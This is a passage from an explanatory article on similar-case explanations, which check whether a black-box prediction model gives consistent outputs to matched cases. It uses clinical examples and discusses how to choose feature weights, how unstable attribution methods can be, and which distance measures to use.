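# Similar-Case Explanations: Checking a Black-Box Model's Consistency on Matched Cases

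## What a similar-case explanation shows

A similar-case explanation helps a user question one prediction of a machine-learning model. The user finds real recorded cases that closely resemble the one the model has just scored, runs the same model on them, and compares the results. If two patients match on nearly everything that bears on their illness, but the model gives one of them five times the other's risk of death, a doctor has reason to doubt at least one of the two predictions. The user must be able to run the model but doesn't need to see how it works inside.

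That makes the method well suited to black-box models. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, use the term for systems that hide their internal logic from the user. A hospital that buys a risk score for pneumonia patients often has such a system. Staff can enter a patient's details and get a number, but the calculation is either a trade secret or too complex for anyone to follow. The model takes in features, such as the patient's age, respiratory rate and blood oxygen, and returns an output, which may be a score (an 8% chance of death within 28 days) or a class (low risk). The outcome is what then happens to the patient, as the hospital records it. Staff have the output within seconds but must wait four weeks for the outcome.

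The query case is the patient being examined, and the reference set is the past admissions available for comparison. The usual search method, k nearest neighbours, computes the distance from the query case to every case in the reference set and keeps the k closest. If k is five, the search for a 71-year-old woman with fast breathing and low oxygen returns the five past patients closest to her on those measurements. For *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (2025), a survey of clinicians, researchers trained a model to predict death in hospital, used it to represent each patient as a list of numbers, and retrieved the patients whose lists were most similar to the query patient's.

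Feature attribution, a more familiar kind of explanation, covers only the query case. It gives each feature a number for how much it contributed to the prediction. For example, her age might add three percentage points to her predicted risk, and her normal blood pressure might subtract one. Two common tools are LIME, which varies the inputs many times and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions, and SHAP, which divides the prediction among the features using a rule from game theory. Attributions can be informative without revealing an inconsistency. Two nearly identical patients could get very different scores, each with a plausible breakdown, and a doctor who saw only one breakdown would not know that the scores differed.

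### The procedure

A similar-case explanation takes five steps.

1. **Choose the matching features.** These are the features on which a neighbour must resemble the query case. For the pneumonia patient they might be age, respiratory rate, oxygen saturation and blood urea. On any feature left off the list, the neighbours are free to differ from her.
2. **Retrieve the neighbours.** A search for the five nearest cases always returns five, even when the nearest is a long way off. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, point out that sparse data can leave the retrieved cases far from the query, which puts their relevance in doubt. So the user has to look at the distances as well as the names.
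3. **Run the model on them.** It should be the version that scored the query case, with each neighbour's full set of features as input, including those that played no part in the matching. Scores copied from old records may come from an earlier version.
4. **Compare the outputs.** With scores, the user looks at the gaps. With classes, the user counts how many neighbours fall in the same class as the query case, and should remember that 49% and 51% can land on opposite sides of a cut-off.
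5. **Investigate any disagreement.** Perhaps a neighbour takes a drug that suppresses the immune system, and the model was right to separate the two patients. Perhaps somebody typed an oxygen reading wrongly. Or the model may react violently to a difference that should not matter.

Comparing the model's scores on matched cases is mechanical, but someone who knows the subject has to decide which cases match and what would be a good reason for a different score.

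### Outputs, outcomes and influence

Three different kinds of display look alike because each puts a handful of real past cases beside the query case. One shows neighbours with the model's outputs, which lets readers check the model's consistency. Another shows neighbours with their true outcomes, which gives evidence about the model's accuracy. The third ranks training cases by influence to show which records shaped the model.

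A similar-case explanation can show that a model is consistent without showing that it is accurate. In an invented example, a model gives a 71-year-old woman with pneumonia an 8% chance of dying within 28 days. The hospital's records contain five close matches.

| Patient | Age | Breaths per minute | Oxygen saturation | Model's output | Outcome at 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query case | 71 | 24 | 91% | 8% | not yet known |
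| A | 70 | 24 | 91% | 7% | died |
| B | 72 | 25 | 90% | 9% | survived |
| C | 71 | 23 | 92% | 8% | died |
| D | 69 | 24 | 92% | 6% | survived |
| E | 73 | 25 | 91% | 10% | died |

The model's outputs are very consistent, with all five neighbours scoring within two points of the patient. But three of the five died, which suggests that the scores are too low. One death would prove little, since some patients with an 8% risk do die. If the five scores were right, three or more deaths in such a group would happen only about four times in a thousand. A hospital that ran the check on a thousand patients should therefore expect about four groups like this by chance alone, which is a reason not to reject the model because of one group. The most likely explanation is that the model underestimates the risk for this kind of patient, and by a similar amount in each case.

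If the model had given her 55% and the rest of the table were unchanged, her score would be at least 45 points higher than that of anyone who resembles her, which would be alarming. Yet the outcomes would seem to support the score, because three of the five similar patients died. A doctor who saw only the outcomes would be reassured, unaware that the model gave no similar patient such a high score. The outcomes are weak support anyway, since three deaths among five patients are compatible with a true death rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

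Recent clinical work often uses neighbours' outcomes, and the more careful papers distinguish these outcomes from the model's behaviour. *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026) uses the share of deaths among five retrieved patients as a standalone risk score, and notes that the language model under study plays no part in producing it. *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (2026) counts outcomes among the 50 nearest patients. For one acutely ill patient with a metabolic disorder, 40% of those neighbours had gone to intensive care and 26% had died within 28 days. The paper adds that such counts do not establish how its model arrives at a prediction. That caveat applies to any display of neighbours' outcomes, because replacing the model would not change the figures.

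A similar-case explanation can also compare a prediction for one case with the recorded outcome of another. In *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, Nugent and Cunningham (2005) compare a drinker's predicted blood alcohol of 26 with a similar drinker's recorded level of 21. The gap combines the model's error with real differences between the two people.

Guidotti and colleagues make a related distinction between accuracy, meaning how well a model predicts unseen cases, and fidelity, meaning how well an explanation imitates the black box. Fidelity is a persistent concern with LIME, which uses one model to explain another. It is hardly a concern when the user reads the black box's own outputs on the neighbours, because no second model is involved. It is still unclear whether five neighbours are enough evidence.

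Similarity is also distinct from influence. Poché and colleagues define influential instances as the training samples with the highest impact on the model's state, and these need not resemble the query case. A mislabelled record of a 40-year-old might have shifted the 71-year-old's score more than the records of the patients most like her did. To find out, an analyst has to estimate how the model would differ without that record, which requires the training data and usually either retraining or access to the model's internals. Comparing outputs requires none of these and can use patients the model never trained on.

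Similarity and influence coincide in one kind of model, the nearest-neighbour method, which computes its prediction from the neighbours' outcomes. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) presents it as an advantage of the method that the neighbours shown are the training cases that drive the prediction. When the model is a neural network, the neighbours shown are only cases that lie near the input.

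### Where the idea came from

Case-based reasoning solves a new problem by recalling how a similar one went. Roger Schank and his students at Yale developed it in the early 1980s, and the standard account has four stages: retrieve a similar case, reuse its solution, revise the solution to fit, and retain the result. Similar-case explanations generally use only the retrieval stage. Another system makes the prediction, and retrieval finds past cases to show beside it.

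*How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks* (Keane and Kenny, 2019) traces how similar-case explanations came to be used with neural networks. Researchers first combined neural networks with case-based reasoning in 1989, but no one used a network for the prediction and a case library for the explanation until 1999. Keane and Kenny call this arrangement a twin system. Two groups arrived at it at about the same time. One, in South Korea, worked on data from semiconductor manufacturing, among other things. The other, in Los Angeles, proposed using similar past patients to explain a network's predictions of deaths from pneumonia, but reported no trial with users. An Irish group developed the idea further in the mid-2000s, largely without reference to the Korean work. Keane and Kenny checked 1,102 search results and found 34 papers on such pairings, which described 21 distinct systems.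 Fewer than five of the papers they examined had adequately tested whether the cases helped anyone understand the model.

In this tradition, the retrieved cases mostly serve to support the prediction. Keane and Kenny give the example of a house-price model whose prediction is credible because similar houses have similar prices. Nugent and Cunningham wanted cases that reinforce the black box's answer. Poché and colleagues consider it a major problem if a retrieved example has a different prediction from the query, because similar examples should reassure the user and this one will confuse them. They are right if the goal is reassurance, but a display that leaves out neighbours with different outputs will show agreement however erratic the model is, so it can't test consistency. A consistency check has to show every close neighbour, whatever the model predicts for it.

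Treating a mismatch as grounds for suspicion is familiar from law. In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, written for a Harvard working group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) held that an explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors in a decision were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar-looking cases got different decisions, or vice versa. They connect the third question with the consistency and integrity of the decision-maker. For example, a bank may properly consider an applicant's income, or even let it decide whether to grant a loan, but it should not give income much more weight for one applicant than for a similar one.

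When a model decides two similar cases differently, the difference gives someone reason to ask why, but doesn't explain it. According to Doshi-Velez and colleagues, society demands an explanation when a decision affects someone else, there is value in knowing whether it was mistaken, and there is some reason to believe that an error occurred. Different decisions for two apparently identical people are one such reason, because they suggest that the decision rested on an unrelated feature or on chance. Similarly, in American civil cases, the complaining party often has to allege a mistake before the other side has to explain itself. A similar-case comparison can provide the basis for that allegation, but any explanation of the decision comes from the investigation that follows.

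If a decision-maker treats two markedly different people alike, it may have overlooked something important. Similar-case explanations will never find such a pair, because they search only for near neighbours.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues also argued that an outsider can examine a model without seeing its internals, by resubmitting a loan application with only the applicant's race changed. Similar-case explanations also work from the outside, but they use real applications instead of altered ones. This avoids the risk that an edited record describes a person who could not exist. But real neighbours usually differ from the query case in several features at once, so the analyst cannot attribute a difference in outputs to any one feature without further work.

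### Which questions it answers

Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, compiled 112 questions that people may have about a machine-learning analysis and marked who would benefit from each answer (data analysts, data scientists, or domain experts such as clinicians). Seventeen of the questions concern the model's output, but none is about whether the model gives similar cases similar outputs.

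The closest question in the catalogue is whether the model is very sensitive to changes in its input. Paterakis and colleagues assign this question to data scientists and propose to answer it with adversarial attacks, which are inputs built to trick the model. A similar-case explanation lets a clinician examine a more modest version of the question, using real patients instead of doctored inputs. It can also help with a question that the catalogue assigns to domain experts, namely which small, plausible changes would lead to a different prediction. A neighbour with a different output is a real example of a small difference that accompanies a different prediction. If every neighbour has the same output as the current case, the display doesn't help answer that question.

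Other entries in the catalogue need other tools. Feature attribution estimates which features moved a prediction and by how much. Influence methods estimate which training cases most influenced it. The catalogue lists separately the question of whether those cases resembled the query, so its compilers did not assume that they would. Finding where the model performs poorly requires data on outcomes, however much the model's outputs agree with each other.

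## Choosing the features to match on

A hospital record may hold several hundred measurements, and no past patient will match the query case on all of them. The nearest cases tend to be poor matches when every feature is put on the same scale and counted equally, because most features have little bearing on the decision. *MALTS* (Parikh, Rudin and Volfovsky, 2018), a paper on matching patients to estimate treatment effects, calls this the "toenail problem": with enough irrelevant features, such as toenail length, the distance between cases stops reflecting anything that matters.

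Suppose a record has 40 unrelated features, and only four of them bear on the risk of death. If all 40 are scaled to the same spread, each contributes equally, on average, to the squared distance between two patients, so the four relevant features account for a tenth of it. The nearest patient will usually be someone who happens to be similar on the 36 irrelevant ones.

The features need some rescaling. Without it, a difference of 20 in platelet count (in thousands per microlitre), which a doctor would ignore, counts as much as a difference of 20 points in oxygen saturation, which could be fatal. But giving every feature the same spread treats them all as equally important, which they aren't.

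The usual remedy is to give each feature a weight. If $q$ is the query case, $c$ a candidate neighbour and $w_j$ the weight on feature $j$, the distance becomes

$$d(q,c)=\sqrt{\sum_j w_j\,(q_j-c_j)^2}$$

A feature with zero weight has no effect on the comparison, and neighbours must match the query case closely on a feature with a large weight. In the following example, the query case is at (0, 0).

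| Candidate | Feature one | Feature two | Distance, unweighted | Distance, weights 0.1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| C2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.27 |

C1 is the nearest neighbour when the features are weighted equally, but C2 is nearest if feature two matters nine times as much as feature one. The order changes once feature two carries more than about 63% of the total weight. Suppose the model gives the query case a 10% risk, C1 12% and C2 45%. A user who retrieved only the nearest case would see a consistent model with equal weights and a large discrepancy with the nine-to-one weighting.

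### Asking an expert

The simplest way to get weights is to ask an expert in the subject. A chest physician could list the half-dozen features that two pneumonia patients must match on before their risks are comparable. This list doesn't depend on the model, which is an advantage when the model may be wrong.

Parikh and colleagues are sceptical of distances that people design by hand. In one established technique, the user divides every feature into bins, and two patients match if they fall in the same bins. Choosing the bins well requires already knowing how far each feature can move without affecting the outcome, which is most of what the analysis was supposed to find out. The many choices also leave room for unintended bias. These objections are strongest when there are hundreds of features. With a dozen, a physician can probably say which ones matter, though not whether respiratory rate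 should have 1.5 times the weight of blood urea.

An expert's list of features can also be hard for non-experts to understand. Nugent and Cunningham point out that a similarity measure may contain a lot of domain knowledge, and that a novice without it may not see why a retrieved case is relevant. So the display should include the matching features and their weights.

### Asking the model

The alternative is to find out which features the model relies on. Global importance gives each feature one weight for all patients. As *RoSHAP* (2026) describes, analysts commonly average the absolute SHAP values of each feature over many cases, rank the features and keep the top ones. They can also scramble the values of one feature at a time and measure how much the model's accuracy falls.

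One weight for everybody is a poor fit for a model in which a feature matters for some patients and not for others. Nugent and Cunningham faced this problem with a neural network that predicted blood alcohol from a person's weight, sex, last meal, time spent drinking and units of alcohol consumed. They wanted weights that held near the query case, and obtained them in four steps:

1. Make many artificial copies of the query case, each with one feature altered. A number gets a controlled amount of random noise, and a category gets a different value.
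2. Run the black box on every copy and record its output.
3. Fit a linear regression to these outputs, giving more influence to the copies closest to the query case.
4. Take the size of each coefficient, ignoring its sign, as the weight on that feature, and search the original training data for the nearest real case.

The third step must weight close copies more heavily because the network's function is curved. For example, blood alcohol rises while the body absorbs the drink and then falls. A straight line fitted to points on both sides of the peak may be almost flat, even if the level is changing quickly at the query case. Giving nearby points more weight brings the line closer to the tangent at the query case, so its slope shows how sensitive the prediction is there.

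Nugent and Cunningham give three examples, all of men who had eaten lunch. The query cases show the network's predictions and the retrieved cases show recorded levels.

| Example | Case | Weight (kg) | Minutes drinking | Units | Blood alcohol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Query | 79 | 200 | 9.9 | 26 |
| A | Retrieved | 70 | 270 | 9.6 | 21 |
| B | Query | 85 | 60 | 4.9 | 12 |
| B | Retrieved | 80 | 60 | 4.9 | 14 |
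| C | Query | 73 | 210 | 0 | 0 |
| C | Retrieved | 69 | 200 | 0 | 0 |

In examples A and B the regression ranked the features in the same order: amount, duration, sex, weight, meal. In example C only the amount mattered. A man who has drunk nothing has no alcohol in his blood whatever he weighs, so changing his weight in step 1 did not change the network's output, and the coefficient for weight was negligible. Matching with global weights would have required a neighbour of similar body weight, but with the local weights a man of 110 kg who had also drunk nothing would have been about as good a match.

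The system also used the same coefficients to write a short text explaining the difference between the two cases. In example A it attributed the lower level to the longer duration and smaller amount, and treated the nine-kilogram difference in weight as negligible. In example B it used a five-kilogram difference to explain a gap of two points. This is odd, because body weight should make more difference after ten units than after five. Either the network or the local regression may be at fault, and a reader cannot tell which from the text. Nugent and Cunningham themselves judged these explanations convincing.

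### LEAFAGE

*LEAFAGE* (Adhikari, Tax and colleagues, 2018) applies a similar idea to models that sort cases into two classes. It also fits a local linear model and uses the coefficients to find similar cases, but it fits the model to real training cases instead of artificial ones and takes those cases from a different place.

LEAFAGE first finds the training case nearest to the query that the black box puts in the opposite class. Adhikari and colleagues assume that this case lies close to the decision boundary, where the model switches from one class to the other. They collect the cases of each class nearest to it, ten per class for every feature in their experiments, and fit a linear classifier to them. They sample near the boundary because a query deep inside one class may have only neighbours of the same class, which don't show what would change the decision. However, the classifier's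 weights then describe the model's behaviour at the boundary, which may be far from the query.

The distance is different too. For a query case $z$, a candidate $t$ and local coefficients $w$, LEAFAGE multiplies two quantities:

$$b(t)=|w\cdot(t-z)|\times\lVert t-z\rVert$$

LEAFAGE multiplies the gap between the two cases' scores on the local linear model by the ordinary distance between them. With coefficients of 0.1 and 0.9, C2 is again nearer than C1 (0.14 against 0.35). A third candidate, C3, is at (0.9, −0.1). Feature one raises its local score by 0.09 and feature two lowers it by 0.09, so the score gap is zero and so is the product. LEAFAGE would therefore rank C3 as a perfect match, although it is the farthest of the three in ordinary distance. Adhikari and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can be zero for cases that differ. This is a serious flaw for a consistency check, because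 C3 counts as similar only because its score is similar.

LIME's local model reproduced the black box's nearby behaviour significantly better than LEAFAGE's in 11 of the 18 combinations of dataset and linear classifier. LEAFAGE's did better in 5 of the 18 combinations with non-linear classifiers. In a test of explanations for house-price predictions, 86 members of the public rated similar houses as more helpful than a chart of feature importance. When they had to predict the model's output for another house, they did worse with the charts than with no explanation, and similar houses gave no significant improvement over no explanation.

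Both methods rightly use slopes as weights rather than the query case's SHAP values, even though software readily produces the latter. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) explains that SHAP divides up the difference between a patient's prediction and the population average. In a model that adds up the effects of its features, a patient of average age therefore gets a SHAP value of about zero for age, even if each extra year raises the predicted risk. If that value were the weight on age, the search could return a 40-year-old and a 95-year-old as her neighbours. Averaging absolute SHAP values over many patients largely avoids this problem, because most patients are not of average age.

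### Learning the weights from outcomes

When researchers have patient records but no trial, they often judge whether a treatment works by comparing each treated patient with similar untreated ones. To do this they have to decide what counts as similar, and some now learn that from data.

MALTS learns how much weight to give each feature when measuring how similar two patients are. Using part of the records, it predicts each patient's outcome from those of similar patients who had the same treatment, and adjusts the weights to make these predictions as accurate as possible. Irrelevant features end up with weights near zero. MALTS then does the matching on the remaining records, so that the weights aren't fitted to chance patterns in the patients being matched. In a simulation with 2,500 people, 15 relevant features and 25 irrelevant ones, MALTS estimated individual treatment effects more accurately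 than the other matching methods and about as accurately as flexible machine-learning models that offer no matched cases to inspect.

A faster approach comes from Lanners, Parikh and colleagues (2023), in *Variable Importance Matching for Causal Inference*. They predict outcomes with LASSO, a form of linear regression that sets the coefficients of unhelpful features to zero, and use the sizes of the remaining coefficients as weights. They also prove that this is a sensible choice if the relationship really is linear. For a linear function $f$ with coefficients $\beta_j$,

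$$|f(x)-f(x')|=\Big|\sum_j \beta_j(x_j-x'_j)\Big|\le\sum_j|\beta_j|\,|x_j-x'_j|$$

The right-hand side is the weighted distance between the two cases (here a sum of absolute rather than squared differences). So two cases at a distance of 0.05 can differ by at most 0.05 in $f$. Among all weightings with the same total, this one gives the smallest worst-case difference at any given distance.

That guarantee is useful for estimating a treatment effect, but it can make a check on a black box meaningless. If $f$ is the black box itself and the weights are its own coefficients, close neighbours must get close outputs, so the model passes the check however bad it is. Suppose a linear model adds 40 percentage points to the risk of anyone admitted to ward 6, for no medical reason. The ward gets a heavy weight, so the search returns other patients from ward 6, whose scores are inflated by the same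 amount. A doctor choosing the matching features would leave out the ward, and comparing the patient with neighbours from other wards would then reveal the 40-point gap.

The source of the weights therefore determines what the comparison tests. Weights from the model test whether its scores change smoothly with the features it relies on, and can reveal sudden jumps. Weights from outcomes or from an expert test whether the model gives similar scores to patients who are medically alike, which is usually what a doctor who doubts a prediction wants to know. Outcome weights can still have the ward 6 problem, because if the hospital sends its sickest patients there, the ward will predict death in the records too.

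Matching on the model's prediction alone is the most circular choice, because a consistency check would then find agreement every time. Causal researchers do something similar when they match people on a predicted outcome, known as a prognostic score. Lanners and colleagues compared this with their own method, which weights features, on partly simulated data about 10,000 students. Both approaches recovered the average treatment effect well (0.249 with feature weights, and 0.251 and 0.260 with two kinds of prognostic score, against a true value of 0.24). But only matching with feature weights produced neighbours who closely resembled each other on the important features. Prognostic matching can therefore estimate an average effect even when the matched people differ on those features.

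Learned weights can also miss a feature entirely. Lanners and colleagues simulated an outcome that depended on the square of one feature, with values spread evenly around zero. High and low values both raised the outcome, so LASSO had no overall linear trend to find. A shallow decision tree identified the feature, and matches based on it gave more accurate estimates. Body temperature could behave like this in a hospital, since fever and hypothermia are both dangerous.

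Causal researchers include a feature when in doubt. *A Two-Stage Interpretable Matching Framework for Causal Inference* (2025) recommends this because omitting an important confounder, a feature that affects both the treatment and the outcome, can greatly increase bias. Its method weights features using two models, one that predicts who gets the treatment and one that predicts the outcome. A similar-case check has no treatment, so it can use only the outcome model. The advice to include doubtful features still applies in part, because a superfluous feature does little harm if its weight is small, whereas omitting an important one lets neighbours differ on it.

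### Why not principal components?

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a common way to shorten a long list of features. It replaces them with combinations of features, ordered by how much of the variation in the data each one captures, and the analyst keeps the first few. This works well for redundant features. But PCA computes the combinations from the features alone, without using the model's output or the patient's outcome. *Iterative Supervised Principal Components* (2017) warns that the leading components therefore may not help predict the target.

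Suppose a patient dataset has ten features with equal variance. Nine measure body size, and each pair of these has a correlation of 0.9. The tenth records how strongly a patient's medicines suppress the immune system and is uncorrelated with the rest. The first principal component is essentially overall size and captures 82% of the variation. The tenth feature forms its own component with 10%, and the remaining eight components have 1% each. An analyst who keeps just enough components to cover 80% of the variation will keep only the first. The search will then match patients on size, and they will have similar immune suppression only by chance, even if the model's score depends mainly on it.

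Keeping two components would have preserved the tenth feature, but the analyst could not have known this from the PCA alone. Supervised versions of PCA can avoid this problem. *A New Reduced-Rank Linear Discriminant Analysis Method and Its Applications* (2015) describes one that first selects features by their individual association with the target and then runs PCA on those. For a similar-case explanation, the target could be the outcome or the model's output, with the consequences described above. Components are also harder to use at the bedside, because a doctor can judge whether two patients have similar oxygen levels but not whether they have similar values of component three.

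### When the weights are unstable

Any weights that come from feature attributions inherit their errors, and recent work has found that attributions are often unstable, sometimes even when the model and the patient stay the same. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, reran SHAP five times on each case, each time with a new random sample of 100 background cases, which SHAP uses to fill in the features it treats as absent. They then compared the three top-ranked features between pairs of runs. On a diabetes dataset with eight features, 30% of the comparisons for one type of neural network differed by more than a benchmark based on randomly perturbed rankings. On a large credit dataset, the figure was 49%. The instability also affected confident predictions.

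Their results are less discouraging for matching than they sound. The attribution values changed little, and the rankings changed largely because several features had nearly equal attributions. This is a good reason to weight all the features by the size of their attributions rather than match on only, say, the top three. With a cut-off, a tiny change in the attributions can swap one matching feature for another and bring in different neighbours, whereas the same change usually alters weighted distances only slightly.

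Correlated features cause a different kind of instability, because a model can use either one with similar results. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) trained 50 models on a standard breast-cancer dataset, changing only the random seed, which also determined how the data were split. Two measures of tumour cells, the largest perimeters and the largest areas, have a correlation of 0.98. Their order of importance differed in 48% of comparisons between models, about as often as if the order were random. Caraker and colleagues prove that when two equally good models rely on the features in opposite orders, any ranking must change between the models, misdescribe one of them, or leave the pair unranked.

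Here too, the consequences are milder for matching than for explanation. Patients who match on perimeter will very nearly match on area, which varies only about a fifth as much among them as it usually does. The greater risk is that correlated features split their importance between them. Suppose three measures of kidney function each receive 10% of the total importance and a single measure of liver function receives 15%. A cut-off at 12% would keep the liver measure and drop all three kidney measures, although kidney function as a whole matters twice as much. Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting the total importance of a correlated group, which is more stable than the figures for its members. A search can likewise give the group a single weight.

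Clinical models show the same problem to varying degrees. On data from the Framingham heart study, *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) compared models trained on different resamplings of the same patients. One model ranked systolic and diastolic blood pressure as its two most important features, while some of the others ranked them at the bottom. For models that predict blood glucose, *Machine Learning for Sensor Analytics* found correlations of only 0.49 to 0.68 between the feature rankings from different portions of the data. *Machine learning prediction of oxygen therapy in pediatric Mycoplasma pneumoniae pneumonia* found much steadier rankings, with the same five features making the top five at least 98 times over 100 resamplings of 165 children. But those rankings are based on averages over all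 the children, and Caraker and colleagues argue that rankings for individual patients are typically at least as unstable.

Differences between retrained models matter less to a hospital that is checking one installed model. The weights it uses should describe that model, and it needs to recompute them when the supplier sends an update. Caraker and colleagues propose averaging attributions over at least 25 retrained models, which someone who can only query a black box cannot do. The averaged attributions would also describe an average model instead of the one that scored the patient. Averaging over 25 models is also not always enough, since for the perimeter and area measures the order still changed about 30% of the time.

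The choice of attribution method also matters. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites a finding by Krishna and colleagues that LIME, SHAP and a third method often gave contradictory results on four real datasets. In tests on intensive-care and hospital records, *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (2026) found that LIME did worse than a random ranking of features in three of nine combinations of model and task. SHAP consistently beat the random ranking, but methods that use the model's internal gradients did better than SHAP. A user without access to those gradients should therefore be wary of weights from LIME alone.

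Interactions between features are harder to handle, because even a stable method can miss them. Suppose a model raises its score sharply only when a patient has both a high fever and low blood pressure, and the query patient has neither. Nugent and Cunningham's procedure changes one feature at a time. Raising only her temperature doesn't change the score, and neither does lowering only her blood pressure, so both features get a weight of zero. The search may then return a patient who has both conditions and a far higher score, and present the two patients as nearly identical. Changing features in pairs would catch this case, but 40 features make 780 pairs, and some interactions involve three or more features.

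One precaution is to repeat the search with several plausible sets of weights, including at least one that doesn't come from the model. SHAP took roughly eight seconds per patient in the hospital-records study, so a few reruns for a single query case take little time. Neighbours that turn up under every weighting are the safest basis for a comparison. If the nearest case changes, as it does between C1 and C2, the user should look at both cases and at the feature where they differ.

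## Finding the neighbouring cases

Once the matching features and their weights are chosen, the search has to combine differences in years, percentage points and yes-or-no answers into one distance. The weighted formula above works if every feature is a number on a comparable scale, but hospital records also contain categories, and numbers with very different distributions.

### Scaling and mixed data

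Analysts usually divide each numeric variable by its standard deviation, its range (highest value minus lowest) or its interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the values). In *Unbiased mixed variables distance*, Van de Velden, Iodice D'Enza and colleagues (2024) simulated 500 cases at a time and measured the average gap between two cases after each kind of scaling.

| Shape of the feature | Standard deviation | Range | Interquartile range |
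|---|---|---|---|
| Bell-shaped | 1.13 | 0.19 | 0.84 |
| Skewed | 0.77 | 0.09 | 1.49 |
| Two-peaked | 1.06 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

A feature with a larger average gap has more influence on the distance, whatever weight the analyst meant to give it. After scaling by range, a two-peaked feature counts more than five times as much as a skewed one. Scaling by standard deviation treats the three shapes most evenly. Range scaling is also very sensitive to errors. If ages run from 18 to 98 and somebody types 710 instead of 71, the scaled distance between two patients 40 years apart falls from 0.5 to less than 0.06.

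Range scaling is nevertheless part of the best-known distance for mixed data, which Gower proposed in 1971:

$$d(q,c)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,d_j(q,c)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

For a numeric feature, $d_j$ is the difference between the two cases' values divided by the feature's range. For a categorical feature, it is 0 if the cases match and 1 if they don't. Gower's method makes an exception for features such as a rare disease. Two patients who both have the disease count as a match, but if both lack it, the formula leaves the feature out.

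*Hybrid Density- and Partition-based Clustering Algorithm for Data with Mixed-type Variables* (2019) explains that the formula gives categories more weight than numbers, because a mismatch on a category always counts as the maximum of 1, which a difference between two numbers rarely reaches. For example, a 71-year-old woman without diabetes has an oxygen saturation of 91%, in a hospital where patients' ages span 80 years and their saturations span 30 points. A diabetic patient with the same age and saturation is at a distance of (0 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.33, from her. A 31-year-old without diabetes and with a saturation of 82% is at (0.5 + 0.3 + 0)/3, or 0.27, and so ranks as the closer match.

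Van de Velden and colleagues correct this by dividing each feature's gap by the average gap on that feature. Suppose the averages are 0.19 for age, 0.09 for oxygen and 0.32 for diabetes (the average when a fifth of patients have it). The corrected gaps add up to 3.1 for the diabetic patient and 6.0 for the 31-year-old, so the diabetic patient is the closer match, as a doctor would expect. Every feature now has the same average gap, and the analyst can then apply the importance weights.

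Some categories have a natural order. *KLEOR* (Cummins and Bridge, 2006), a paper on choosing cases for explanations, gives the example of a drinker's last meal, which might be nothing, a snack, lunch or a full meal. When the order is used, the distance between "nothing" and "a snack" is a third instead of 1.

### Exact matches, bands and radii

A weighted distance lets a close match on one feature make up for a poor match on another, which is unacceptable for some features. For example, a patient on chemotherapy is a bad match for one with a healthy immune system, however close their ages. The search can require an exact match on such features, set tolerance bands for others (age within three years, oxygen within two points), and rank the remaining patients by weighted distance.

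Each added condition shrinks the pool of matching cases. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 past admissions, of whom half are women and 90% have normal immune systems, and the bands for age, breathing rate and oxygen include 10%, 25% and 35% of patients. If these features are independent, about 39 patients meet all five conditions. Adding a band for blood urea that includes a quarter of patients would leave about ten.

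The user also has to choose between a fixed number of neighbours and a fixed radius. With a fixed number of five, a 71-year-old with ordinary pneumonia may get five patients much like her, while a 24-year-old with a rare lung disease gets five who have little in common with him. With a fixed radius, the search might return 40 patients for her and none for him. The empty result is useful because it shows that the records contain no one similar enough to compare with him.

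*Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* (2020) asks what minimum similarity an explanation should require, but there is no general answer. For patients, one defensible radius is the largest difference that a doctor would ignore. Another is the typical difference between two sets of readings taken an hour apart from the same stable patient. A sensible compromise is to show at most, say, ten neighbours within the radius and state how many it contains in total.

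### Training cases and held-out cases

The reference set can contain the model's training records or records held out from training. Held-out records are better for a consistency check because outputs on training records may reflect memorisation.

A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, can score a patient it trained on largely by her own recorded outcome. In the standard version, each tree trains on a random sample that includes any given patient about 63% of the time. If the trees grow until every final branch holds patients with only one outcome, each tree that trained on a patient returns her recorded outcome. Suppose the remaining trees give her an average risk of death of 8%. The forest's score for her is then about 66% if she died (63% + 0.37 × 8%) and about 3% if she survived (0.37 × 8%).

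When the model scores patients it was trained on, the scores can mostly reflect what happened to them. Two nearly identical patients can score 66% and 3% because one died and the other didn't. A doctor who saw those scores would suspect the model of being erratic, though it may be consistent on new patients.

*Privacy-Preserving Explainable AIoT Application via SHAP Entropy Regularization* (2025) describes a privacy attack in which the attacker compares a record's SHAP values with those of training cases and takes a close match as a sign that the record was also in the training data.

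A hospital that buys a model can normally use its own past admissions as the reference set, provided the supplier didn't train on them. A developer has to hold some records out of training for this purpose, which leaves fewer to search, so the nearest neighbours are more distant.

### Retrieval by SHAP values

The distances so far compare the features of two cases. In *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) tested whether comparing the two cases' explanations is more useful. They worked with Rabobank, a Dutch bank whose fraud analysts review the transactions a model flags. An earlier study by the same team had suggested that SHAP explanations alone did not help people make better decisions about alerts.

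Weerts and colleagues argued for comparing explanations using the example of a decision tree that first splits payments at $10,000. Two otherwise identical payments, one just above that amount and one just below, go down different branches, and their predictions may then rest on entirely different grounds. The researchers doubted that the second payment was good evidence about the prediction for the first. They compared four distances, all using the weighted formula from the previous section.

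| Distance | What it compares | Weight on each feature |
|---|---|---|
| Feature values | Feature values | Equal |
| SHAP values | SHAP values | Equal |
| Globally weighted | Feature values | Average absolute SHAP value over the whole dataset |
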